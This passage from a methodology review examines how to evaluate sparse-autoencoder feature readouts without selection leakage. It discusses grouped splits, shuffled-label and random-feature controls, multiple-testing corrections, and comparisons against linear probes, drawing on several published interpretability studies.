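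Roth estimates that around 90% of the 0.040 gap was chance at the typical dataset size. Roth assumes that the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds is pure noise, and uses it to measure the noise in the model comparison. The seed gain was 0.045 in one experiment but 0.016 in another, which used random forests. If noise contributed only 0.016, it would account for 40% of the gap. Roth acknowledges not having verified the assumption about seeds.

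The gap was larger on small datasets. In a separate experiment, it was 0.115 at 50 rows, 0.083 at 100 and 0.049 at 500. Those figures include larger real differences, because the leaky version could choose between several algorithms while the clean one used only one. But the gap still shrank as rows were added, which agrees with the calculation for null features.

Selecting features before splitting the data had an average effect of 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer columns than rows. The average was 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, and individual effects reached 0.10 where the numbers of columns and rows were about equal. A readout with 16,384 features and 100 names has 164 candidate features for every example, far outside that range. Roth's averages therefore almost certainly understate how much this leak would inflate the result here.

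The damage from duplicated rows depended on the model. When 10% of test rows also appeared in training, the standardised effect was 0.44 for logistic regression and 1.11 for decision trees, which can memorise individual rows. An average of ten features can memorise little, so its effect should be closer to that of logistic regression, unless the selection includes features specific to one person.

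### BioRefusalAudit

Selection problems also occur in published work on sparse autoencoders, though the authors sometimes report them openly. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, built a score over one hackathon weekend to test whether a model's refusals of dangerous biology questions reflect its internal activity. The score is

$$D(s,f) = 1 - \cos(f,\ T^{\top}s)$$

Here s describes the response with five weights, such as how far it is a refusal or an answer. The vector f contains five averages of autoencoder features, for categories such as biological content and refusal. The 5 × 5 matrix T converts s into the internal activity expected with that response. A high D means the response and the activity do not match.

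On the Gemma 2 2B chat model, with a 16K Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 12, the average D was 0.467 on 23 harmless prompts and 0.669 on 22 prompts close to hazardous topics, a Cohen's d of 1.29. But DeLeeuw had fitted T on the same 75 prompts that produced this result. When T was fitted on a separate set of prompts, the harmless prompts had the higher average D, with a Cohen's d of −0.967.

This looks like typical overfitting, but the separate prompts also used different framings, so the reversal could reflect the change in the kind of prompt, a poor fit, or both. Fitting T on half of the original prompts and testing it on the other half would help separate these explanations. DeLeeuw discloses the problem and describes the main values as a demonstration of the method, not as validated measurements.

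A second concern is that DeLeeuw chose the features by Cohen's d between hazardous and harmless samples, and the paper doesn't specify whether those samples came from the 75 prompts. If they did, selection alone could produce a d that would be considered very large in most fields. With groups of 23 and 22 prompts, the best of 16,384 normally distributed null features would have a d of about 1.19, not far below 1.29. The comparison is rough, since D combines many features and T was not fitted directly to the hazard levels.

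A later result in the paper has a different flaw. On Gemma 4, D separated answers from refusals perfectly, with means of 0.896 and 0.249. But the type of response is one of D's two inputs, so D could separate them even if the internal activity were identical on every prompt. The standard deviations within the two groups were only 0.001 and 0.004, which suggests that the internal part hardly varied. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this flaw, because D would use the response type there too.

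### A failure audit of GPT-2

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that predict when GPT-2 small will make a mistake. The model was given 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and it failed on 61 of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the 24,576 features of a layer-8 autoencoder by absolute Cohen's d and trained logistic regressions on the highest-ranked ones, with five-fold cross-validation.

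| Inputs | AUROC | Did the ranking include the test folds? |
|---|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.839 | Evidently yes |
| Best 10 features | 0.837 | Evidently yes |
| Best 50 features | 0.920 | Evidently yes |
| Best 100 features | 0.927 | Evidently yes |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 | No ranking |
| Residual stream, 768 numbers | 0.929 | No ranking |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used one fixed ranking for all five folds and computed their reported d values from all 300 prompts. So they evidently used the test prompts from every fold to make the ranking, which is the leak that Ambroise and McLachlan warned about.

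The leak probably made little difference here. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the largest absolute d among 24,576 normally distributed null features would be about 0.6. The top feature had 2.93, and 105 features exceeded 0.8, so the top hundred probably contained few null features. The regression on all the features, with no selection, scored as high as the one on the best hundred. The leak could only raise the selected features' score, so it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion that they predict no better than the raw residual stream.

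The differences between the highest scores are too small to interpret, since the standard deviation across folds was between 0.011 and 0.023 for these rows. Confidence intervals computed from such folds also tend to be too narrow, because the folds share training data. In Roth's study, 95% confidence intervals computed in the usual way contained the true AUROC only 55% of the time.

The prompts caused a more serious problem. The top feature, whose published description mentions cryptographic keys, fired almost only on sentences in which someone handed over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on 19 of the other 255. Checking whether the prompt contains the word "keys" would give an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the best feature. Cross-validation cannot detect this problem, however carefully one ranks the features, because random folds put sentences about keys in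 both the training and test sets.

Which feature ranked first was also partly luck. The top ten had d values between 2.66 and 2.93, too close together for their order to mean much. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the original feature never came first again. The failures on "keys" persisted in all five runs. Removing the feature's contribution from the residual stream lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of restoring it. A signal can be real even when the feature selected for it is interchangeable with many others.

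### Choosing autoencoders by test score in the 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues warn that trying many autoencoders and keeping the one with the best test AUROC could make autoencoders look better than ordinary probes when they are not. For each dataset, they ranked features on training data and chose between methods by validation score. But they had first narrowed down the Gemma Scope collection by comparing every autoencoder's average test AUROC, which led them to keep the autoencoder with the highest L0 at each of three widths.

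This is technically selection leakage, but the effect is very small because averaging over 113 datasets, with about 1,945 test examples each, cancels most of the chance variation. If every autoencoder were equally good, the average AUROC of a useless probe would vary by only about 0.001, so the best of a hundred would gain roughly 0.003. This bias favours the autoencoders, and the ordinary probes still did better overall, so the choice makes the study's negative result slightly stronger.

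The choice of layer favoured the ordinary probes rather than the autoencoder readout. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their experiments at layer 20 because the ordinary probes performed best there, and the autoencoder features might have done relatively better at another layer.

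## Data splits and controls that keep the test honest

Selection leakage can leave no trace in the test score, so a researcher has to prevent it by working in an order that keeps the test data out of every choice:

1. Define the label, including what to do with refusals and with entities the model half knows.
2. Put related prompts into groups, and assign whole groups to calibration or test before computing any statistic.
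3. Rank the features on one part of the calibration data, and compute their signs, means and standard deviations there.
4. Choose the layer, autoencoder, k and threshold on the other part.
5. Freeze the readout by saving every feature index and constant.
6. Score the test data once.
7. Report the AUROC with an interval obtained by resampling groups.

All prompts about one entity belong in the same group, including prompts that use an alias, such as Earvin Johnson for Magic Johnson. Prompts that share a template or a source can also form groups. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria cell images, uses a safeguard worth copying, a check on every split that stops the program if any patient appears on both sides.

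Holding out two kinds of group at once, such as entities and templates, leaves many prompts unused. For example, 80 entities with one prompt each in five templates give 400 prompts. If the test covers 24 new entities in one new template, it has only 24 prompts, and the calibration data has 56 × 4 = 224. The other 152 prompts go unused because each combines a held-out entity with a calibration template or a calibration entity with the held-out template.

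Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a similar order when they trained linear classifiers on autoencoder features to detect harmful requests. They grouped exact and near duplicates, then split 1,800 prompts into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 24, which had a validation AUROC of 0.935, while the other two candidate layers had 0.918 and 0.919. The frozen classifier scored 0.919 on the test prompts. Its threshold, set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation prompts, flagged 6.0% of harmless test prompts. Both results were slightly worse on the test prompts, as expected, because choosing a layer and a threshold on the validation prompts favours whichever happened to do well there. The differences are small enough to be noise, however.

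If the researcher changes the readout because of a disappointing test result, the test names have become calibration data, and she needs new names for the next test.

To compute a 95% interval for the AUROC, a researcher draws as many groups as the test set contains, with replacement, and keeps all the prompts in each group drawn. She calculates the AUROC, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* for a probe that detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Their 1,200 trials came from 30 argument structures, so they resampled structures. The AUROC was 0.964, with an interval from 0.950 to 0.976.

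Treating the 1,200 trials as independent would have given an interval of almost the same width, because each structure supplied both valid and invalid conclusions, so its peculiarities affected both classes. Grouping matters much more for prompts about entities, because all the prompts about one entity usually have the same label.

### Nested cross-validation

With only a few dozen entities, a single split leaves too few for selection and too few for testing. Nested cross-validation uses every entity for both, though never in the same round:

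1. Divide the entities into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four into inner folds. For each candidate layer, k and so on, rank features on all but one inner fold, score the one left out, and average over the inner folds.
3. With the best settings, rank the features again on all four outer folds and fit the constants.
4. Score the outer fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

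*RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of model fits in the inner search as K × L × n, for K outer folds, L inner folds and n candidate settings. Five outer folds, three inner folds and 60 settings require 900 fits. This is practical for a readout because the activations don't depend on the labels, so the language model only has to process each prompt once.

How much nesting matters depends on what is being chosen. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), selecting features before cross-validation gave 93.3% accuracy on random labels, while selecting them inside the folds gave 51.7%. Nesting matters less when there are only a few options, because chance has less room to inflate the score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used the inner folds only to choose among ten sizes for a probe of answer correctness, and for Qwen2-7B the AUROC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without it.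 Villuri and colleagues chose only the layer inside each fold, from a few dozen. All 30 folds picked layer 18, and the result matched the version without nesting to within 0.001.

The inner folds should be grouped too. *The Confidence Manifold* grouped only its outer folds. That can't inflate the outer score, but it can cause the inner search to select settings that rely on recognising individual entities.

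Each outer fold produces its own list of features, so the average score describes the selection procedure rather than any one readout, as *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) explains for gene selection in Parkinson's disease. The average estimates how well the procedure does on new entities when it learns from four fifths of the data. To get a readout to use, the researcher runs the procedure once more on all the entities. This readout should do about as well or slightly better, but no entities remain to test it on.

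*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) does not report the standard deviation across its grouped folds because it would mostly reflect which groups each fold held out.

The Parkinson's study also reports how often each gene was selected across 15 folds, and a readout paper can do the same for features. But a high frequency is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two training sets in a five-fold design share three quarters of their examples. The best null feature from the earlier calculation has a z of 4 on all the data, so its expected z on a random 80% is 4 × √0.8 = 3.6. A feature needs a z of about 3.2 to make the top ten, so it would be selected in roughly four folds out of five. Selecting features separately on two halves of the data that share no entities is a better test of whether a feature recurs.

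### Shuffled labels

Rerunning the whole selection on shuffled labels shows what score the procedure can reach when there is nothing to find. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, repeats every step from ranking to scoring, and does this B times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \text{AUROC}_b \ge \text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}\}}{B+1}$$

*Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) proves that permutation p-values are valid if 1 is added to the numerator and denominator and ties count against the observed result. With B permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for modelling neural activity, recommends 50 shuffles only for screening because they cannot give a p-value below about 0.02.

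Shuffled scores can vary widely. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe that distinguished two forms of dementia from brain recordings had an AUROC of 0.670. With shuffled labels, its AUROC averaged 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The p-value was 0.099, so the original score was weak evidence of any relationship.

If the average of the shuffled scores is well above 0.5 on held-out data, information is leaking from the test into the selection. To catch entities shared across the split, the researcher should shuffle labels by entity, so that every prompt about LeBron James gets the same random label. If his prompts appear in both calibration and test, a feature specific to his name will then predict that label and raise the score. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt would hide this leak. It would also make the spread of shuffled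 scores too narrow, because prompts about one player are not independent. When a group contains both labels, as in the logic trials, shuffling within groups is appropriate.

A claim about a single feature requires comparing that feature with the best one in each shuffled run, not a typical one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this by comparing the largest observed difference with the distribution of largest differences under shuffled labels. It also warns that dividing by a feature's standard deviation made the statistic larger under random labels than under real ones. Comparing held-out AUROCs for the whole readout avoids that problem.

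Shuffling the labels removes every association between them and the prompts, including accidental ones. A readout that detects odd spellings will therefore pass this control easily if unknown players tend to have odd names.

### Random features

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) pairs shuffled labels with random directions that have the same covariance as the model's activations. The shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the result, and the random directions test whether any typical direction would have done as well.

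The equivalent control for a readout replaces each selected feature with a random one that fires about as often on the calibration names. The researcher fits the random set's signs and constants on the calibration data as usual, scores it on the test data, and repeats this with a hundred or more sets. Random sets can do well when the property affects many features at once. For instance, if known names produce longer residual-stream vectors, almost any ten active features will separate them from unknown ones. At least one hallucination detector built on autoencoder features barely beat random features.

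If random sets of ten features average 0.72 and the ten selected features score 0.75, the readout still predicts the label, but its feature list explains very little, because the descriptions of ten other features would account for the result just as well.

### Partly random autoencoders

Another control keeps the selection unchanged and makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second kept each decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had an encoder fixed at random directions, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. All the Gemma versions had 73,728 features and were trained on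 500 million tokens.

For each of several concepts, such as sentiment or programming language, they then selected the one or five features with the largest mean difference and trained a linear probe on them. The table gives the probes' accuracy at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for one autoencoder design. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Autoencoder | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
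| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

The paper's abstract overstates the results when it describes the restricted versions as matching the trained autoencoders. The trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-feature comparisons across layers, models and designs, even with only three training runs of each. The gap was larger at layer 19, where the trained autoencoder scored 0.806 and the best restricted one scored 0.758. The results do support the claim that most of the accuracy above guessing doesn't require fully learned features.

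A readout never uses the decoder, so the random encoder is the fairest comparison. With one feature, the random encoder had 62% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing (0.138 out of 0.221), and with five features it had 66%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. This differs from overfitting, because a random direction that happens to point partly towards a concept will still predict it on new text.

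Beating this control is therefore evidence that the autoencoder's training helped. If the autoencoder doesn't beat it, the score can still be a valid predictor, but we lose the reason to treat the selected features as units that the model itself uses. Good descriptions of the features wouldn't restore that reason, because features from the autoencoder with a nearly random decoder can be described almost as well. When a language model predicted from a feature's description which texts would activate it, its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the other.

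Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features occurred much more often than others, three of the four autoencoder designs tested, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The data had 32 features per dimension and no correlations between features, so the recovery rate may not carry over to Gemma Scope. Still, the result shows that good reconstruction does not establish that an autoencoder has found the right features.

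Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. A researcher with a readout can run a version of this control without any training by drawing random encoder directions, setting each threshold so that the feature fires as often as a Gemma Scope feature, and repeating the selection.

### Withholding a template or a transformation

A test on new entities can still share its wording with the calibration data. To check whether the selected features depend on that wording, the researcher can withhold a whole template from feature selection.

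Mei and Ma ran a test of this kind on features that change when the prompt does. They took 1,000 prompts and applied six types of change, such as adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper. Each type had five operators, or specific ways of making the change, and each operator had three versions. For each prompt, they kept up to 20 features that moved in the same direction under at least four of the five operators. Then they checked whether those features moved in the same direction on texts not used for selection. They ran the test on 27 autoencoders from eight language models.

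| Features and test texts | Same direction |
|---|---|
| Selected features, new versions of the same operators | 94–96% |
| Selected features, an operator withheld from selection (had to respond to all four others) | 89% |
| Selected features, an operator withheld from selection (had to respond to three of the four others) | 85% |
| Random features from the same candidates, new versions of the same operators | 76% |

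The random features scored 76%, so 50% would be the wrong baseline here. The selected features beat that score by about 19 points on new versions of familiar operators, but by only 9 to 14 points on an unfamiliar operator. The second comparison is rough because the random features were not tested on withheld operators. Still, testing only on new versions of familiar operators would have overstated how well the selection generalises.

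For a knowledge readout, a researcher could select features on four question templates and test on the fifth, or select on players, movies and cities and test on songs. When Ferrando and colleagues searched for general entity features, they required a good score on all four entity types, so they had no type left to test on.

### Corrections for many tests

The controls so far evaluate a whole readout or its best feature. A researcher who claims that particular features are related to the label also has to account for how many she tested. If none of the 16,384 features is related to the label, about 819 will still have a p-value below 0.05.

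The Holm-Bonferroni method limits the probability of selecting even one null feature to α. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

$$\frac{\alpha}{M-i+1}$$

Holm's procedure goes through the features from the smallest p-value up and accepts them until one misses its cutoff. With 16,384 features and α = 0.05, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.000003. With 50 names per class, that requires an observed effect size (d) of about 0.9. A real feature with a true d of 0.5 would pass only about 2% of the time, although it has a 23% chance of ranking in the top ten. With 200 names per class, it would pass about two times in three. Getting p-values this small by shuffling labels is impractical because it would take at least 327,679 shuffles.

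The false discovery rate is a looser standard. It is the expected share of null features among those selected. The usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, finds the largest i for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and selects the i features with the smallest p-values. If q = 0.1 and it selects 20 features, the cutoff is 0.00012, which is 40 times as lenient as the first Holm-Bonferroni cutoff. About two of the 20 may be null. For a readout this is usually the better trade, because two null features in an average of 20 do little harm. But the guarantee requires the features to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

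Model-X knockoffs allow for correlated features. The method creates a fake copy of each feature that has the same relationships with the other features but, given the real ones, no connection to the label. It then fits one model to the originals and copies together and computes, for feature j,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where the two β's are the weights of the original and its copy. For a null feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many null features have W above t. The method selects every feature with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t that satisfies

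$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With q = 0.1, the left side can't fall to 0.1 unless at least ten features pass. The method therefore returns either no features or at least ten, so it can't directly produce a three-feature readout.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The paper kept the 512 of 32,768 features at layer 3 that had the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them as related to whether the review was positive. Their average W was 0.363, compared with 0.011 for the rest.

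The paper concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of real features it misses. The paper also interprets the features with the most negative W as actively misleading, but null features produce negative values by chance, and the method depends on this.

The 10% limit is uncertain. It holds if the copies reproduce the joint distribution of the real features, but the study generated them from a normal distribution. Unlike real activations, these copies can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, so the model may be able to tell originals from copies for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

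### Why a significant feature may predict poorly

Significance depends on the size of a difference and the number of examples, so a tiny difference can be significant in a large dataset. With 2,048 positive and 2,048 negative sentences, the standard error of d is about 0.031. A feature with an observed d of 0.15 would pass the strictest Holm-Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 features, even though its AUROC would be only 0.54, assuming normally distributed activations.

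The knockoff study reports a training accuracy of 77.4% but no held-out score. In one place it attributes that accuracy to the selected features alone, and in another to a model with all 512 features and their copies. Without a held-out score, we can't tell how well the 129 selected features would classify new reviews.

Ten features that each have a modest effect size (d) may all miss the corrected significance cutoff in a small dataset and still make a good readout together. Correcting for multiple tests supports claims about individual features, so measuring how well the features predict together requires a held-out test.

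### A budget for 400 prompts

Suppose a researcher has 400 labelled prompts, five for each of 40 known and 40 unknown entities. A reasonable single split uses 40 entities (200 prompts) for ranking features, 16 (80 prompts) for choosing settings and 24 (120 prompts) for the test. Half the entities in each part are known.

The precision of the test depends on how similar the scores are for prompts about the same entity. If their correlation within each class is ρ and each entity has m prompts, then N prompts are worth roughly

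$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 120 test prompts are worth 120/3 = 40, or 20 per class. A standard approximation for the variance of an AUROC of A, with n independent prompts per class, is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2\right)}{n^2}$$

For A = 0.8 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.071, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. The table gives the half-width of that interval for two designs.

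| Design | Entities scored | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 24 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Nested, five folds of 16 entities | 80 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The other two parts of the single split also have little data. With ρ = 0.5, the ranking data is equivalent to about 33 independent prompts per class, so the best null feature would have a d of about 1. On the 16 entities used for choosing settings, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing settings on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but it would still be wise to fix the layer and autoencoder in advance and compare only two or three values of k.

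Nested cross-validation makes better use of the 80 entities because it ranks features on 64 of them at a time and scores all 80. Its intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow, as cross-validation intervals usually are.

Collecting more entities would help more than either design. If the 400 prompts came from 400 different entities, a single split with 120 test prompts would have a half-width of 0.08 instead of 0.14, and the ranking data would be equivalent to 100 prompts per class instead of 33.

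## Results on held-out and shifted data, beside a linear probe

A readout that passes every control in the last section can still be a worse choice than a linear probe trained on the same examples. The probe might predict the label better, and it needs no autoencoder or feature selection. Several groups have compared the two on data that neither method was trained on, and the linear probe has usually performed better.

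### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Each of their 113 datasets contains texts labeled yes or no on one question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the layer-20 residual stream at the last token.

They built two groups of classifiers from these vectors. The feature-based probes were regressions on the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference, taken from Gemma Scope autoencoders of three widths. The baselines were a linear probe, a regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the raw vectors.

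To avoid choosing by test score, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC for each dataset and recorded only that method's test AUROC. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the feature-based probes added. If the features are useful, adding these probes should raise the average test score.

Average test performance fell slightly when feature-based probes were added to the baselines and the method with the best validation score was chosen for each dataset. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this rule picked a feature-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. On those 14, the feature-based probes must have done worse on average than the baselines they replaced. Adding a method can lower test performance because validation scores are partly luck, and each extra method is another chance for a worse classifier to score highest.

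Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since a ready-made list of concepts should help least when data is plentiful. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method by validation score, with and without features |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positives, in training and test | Best method by validation score, with and without features |
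| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped, test labels left alone | Linear probe against 128 features |
| Shifted prompts | 300 altered test prompts for each of eight datasets | Linear probe against one feature-based probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation data doesn't resemble the test data, so choosing a method by its validation score would be misleading. The comparison there uses two fixed methods instead.

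Features gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting of the first three conditions, even though the rule picked them on as many as 40 datasets. The linear probe generally did better on the shifted prompts. The result with few examples matters most for reading out knowledge, because a researcher with a hundred labelled names might hope features would make up for the lack of data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight sparse autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Later designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

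### The pooling illusion

These results conflicted with preliminary work at Anthropic in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that features could slightly outperform raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. They used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token, so they tested whether pooling explained the difference.

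On a random selection of 60 datasets, with 128 features, last-token feature probes beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the features raised the win rate to 19.6%, but the feature probes then drew on the whole text while the baselines still used only the last token. In a long text, the last token may hold little information about a useful word that appeared early.

Bricken and colleagues had pooled their baseline too, by taking the maximum of each entry of the residual-stream vector. This is a poor way to pool raw activations, because the maximum of a single entry rarely means anything. A stronger baseline learns which tokens to read:

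$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot x_u}}$$

Here xₜ is the vector at token t. The learned vector v acts as an ordinary linear probe, and the learned vector q sets how much weight each token gets. The features' win rate fell to 8.7% when this baseline was available and both methods could use either pooling or the last token.

None of the three percentages is possible with 60 datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some datasets were presumably left out of the comparison. With so few wins, the exact rates depend on a handful of datasets. The lesson about baselines holds regardless of the exact rates, because using more of the text gives a method an advantage unrelated to autoencoders.

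### Why a clean test on similar data is not enough

A held-out test can't detect a pattern that holds throughout the dataset and nowhere else, such as the link between "the keys" and failure in the GPT-2 audit.

Kantamneni and colleagues' "mentions of living rooms" feature shows how much this can matter. It detected the phrase "living room" in held-out English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. After they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC was 0.64. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. (A feature that never fired would score exactly 0.5, so it must still have responded to something in the French sentences.)

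The English test was valid and the feature's description was accurate, but the description doesn't mention that the feature works only in English. Removing the features whose descriptions looked irrelevant, the remedy described earlier, recovered only a small part of what the readouts lost on shifted prompts. The loss therefore came mainly from relevant features that stopped working, not from accidental correlations.

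**Harmful intent.** At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected better results from features, because a readout that uses a few features for concepts such as danger or violence has less room to fit chance patterns in the dataset than a probe with thousands of weights. They tested this on the 9B chat version of Gemma 2 by detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

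The label depends on what the user wants, even if the model refuses. They made some harmful prompts harder to detect by adding jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The shifted test used different versions of everything:

| | Training | Shifted test |
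|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play or persona prompts, one computer-generated suffix | Two others |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore this instruction | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

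The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. If Smith and colleagues had tested only on prompts of the same kind, the 20 features and the linear probe would have looked about equally good.

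The autoencoders in the original release were trained on ordinary text, even the ones for the chat model, so the team trained them further on real chat responses. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

While inspecting features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training the final classifiers. This favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the giveaways and done worse on shifted prompts. Even so, the team found the results discouraging. These and negative results from other groups led them to put less priority on basic research into sparse autoencoders, though they kept using the autoencoders.

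**Answerable questions.** In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model represents that it has enough information to answer a question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and autoencoders with 131K features at layers 20 and 31. They searched for features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage either answers or does not. At layer 31, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

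They then applied the same classifiers, without refitting, to four other kinds of question:

- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD;
- passages with yes-or-no questions;
- equations that may contain an undefined variable, such as n × t when only n and u have values;
- questions about the age of a named person, who is either a celebrity such as Gerard Butler or someone unfamiliar such as "Tania Scott".

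Neither method transferred reliably. At layer 31, several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the linear probe on the short passages, but the features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The linear probe did badly on the celebrities, where a few features did considerably better. The linear probe's near-perfect transfer on harmful intent therefore cannot be assumed for other properties.

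The celebrity questions are the closest to entity recognition, and they show that "answerable" can mean different things. A SQuAD question is answerable because the passage contains the answer, but a question about Gerard Butler's age is answerable only if the model learned his age in training. A feature can track whether a passage contains the answer without tracking whether the model learned it. Heindrich and colleagues did find features at layer 20 that worked for the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them.

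Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. That comparison is a little strict, because a researcher needs labels for a new dataset to identify its best single feature.

Shifted data can also change which training choices look worthwhile. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on emails and tested them on both emails and text messages. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples raised the AUROC by 0.045 on emails but by only 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 positives, it lowered the AUROC on text messages by 0.011.

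### Properties spread over many features

The number of features a readout needs can depend heavily on the label, even when the prompts, layer and token are the same. In the study of unnecessary clarifying questions, Zavattari and colleagues gave the 2B chat model a one-line task, such as shipping a particular draft, and a list of three items. Each task appeared twice with identical wording, once with a list that made the request clear and once with a list that made it ambiguous.

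Ten features were enough to predict the model's behaviour (whether it would ask a question). But even fifty features did worse than the linear probe on the belief label (whether the request was ambiguous), with an AUROC of 0.80 against the probe's 0.99.

The behaviour may be easier to read than ambiguity because the model is about to write either "ASK" or "ACTION", so its choice is close to a choice of one word. Some features that tracked the behaviour had descriptions about questions and the word "action". Ambiguity depends on how the request relates to all three items, and no particular word goes with it.

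The shortfall may arise because the information is spread thinly over many features. If fifty independent, equally useful and normally distributed features together have an AUROC of 0.80, each has a standardised difference of only 0.17. The combined difference grows with the square root of the number of features, so reaching an AUROC of 0.99 would take about 380 of them.

Features this weak are very hard to select. In the earlier calculation, the best of 16,384 null features had a standardised difference of 0.25 even with 500 examples per class, so it would outrank a typical real feature here. A linear probe avoids this problem by using a single direction in the residual stream along which all the small differences add up, so it doesn't have to find the features one at a time.

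The other explanation is that the autoencoder's features lack some of the information, in which case no value of k would be enough. Smith and colleagues tested this for harmful intent by training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder columns, so a linear probe on it is a weighted sum of all the features. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original vector on ordinary test prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. When the autoencoders were trained further on chat data, the gap on shifted prompts was 0.039. The reconstruction was therefore missing some information that mattered for generalising.

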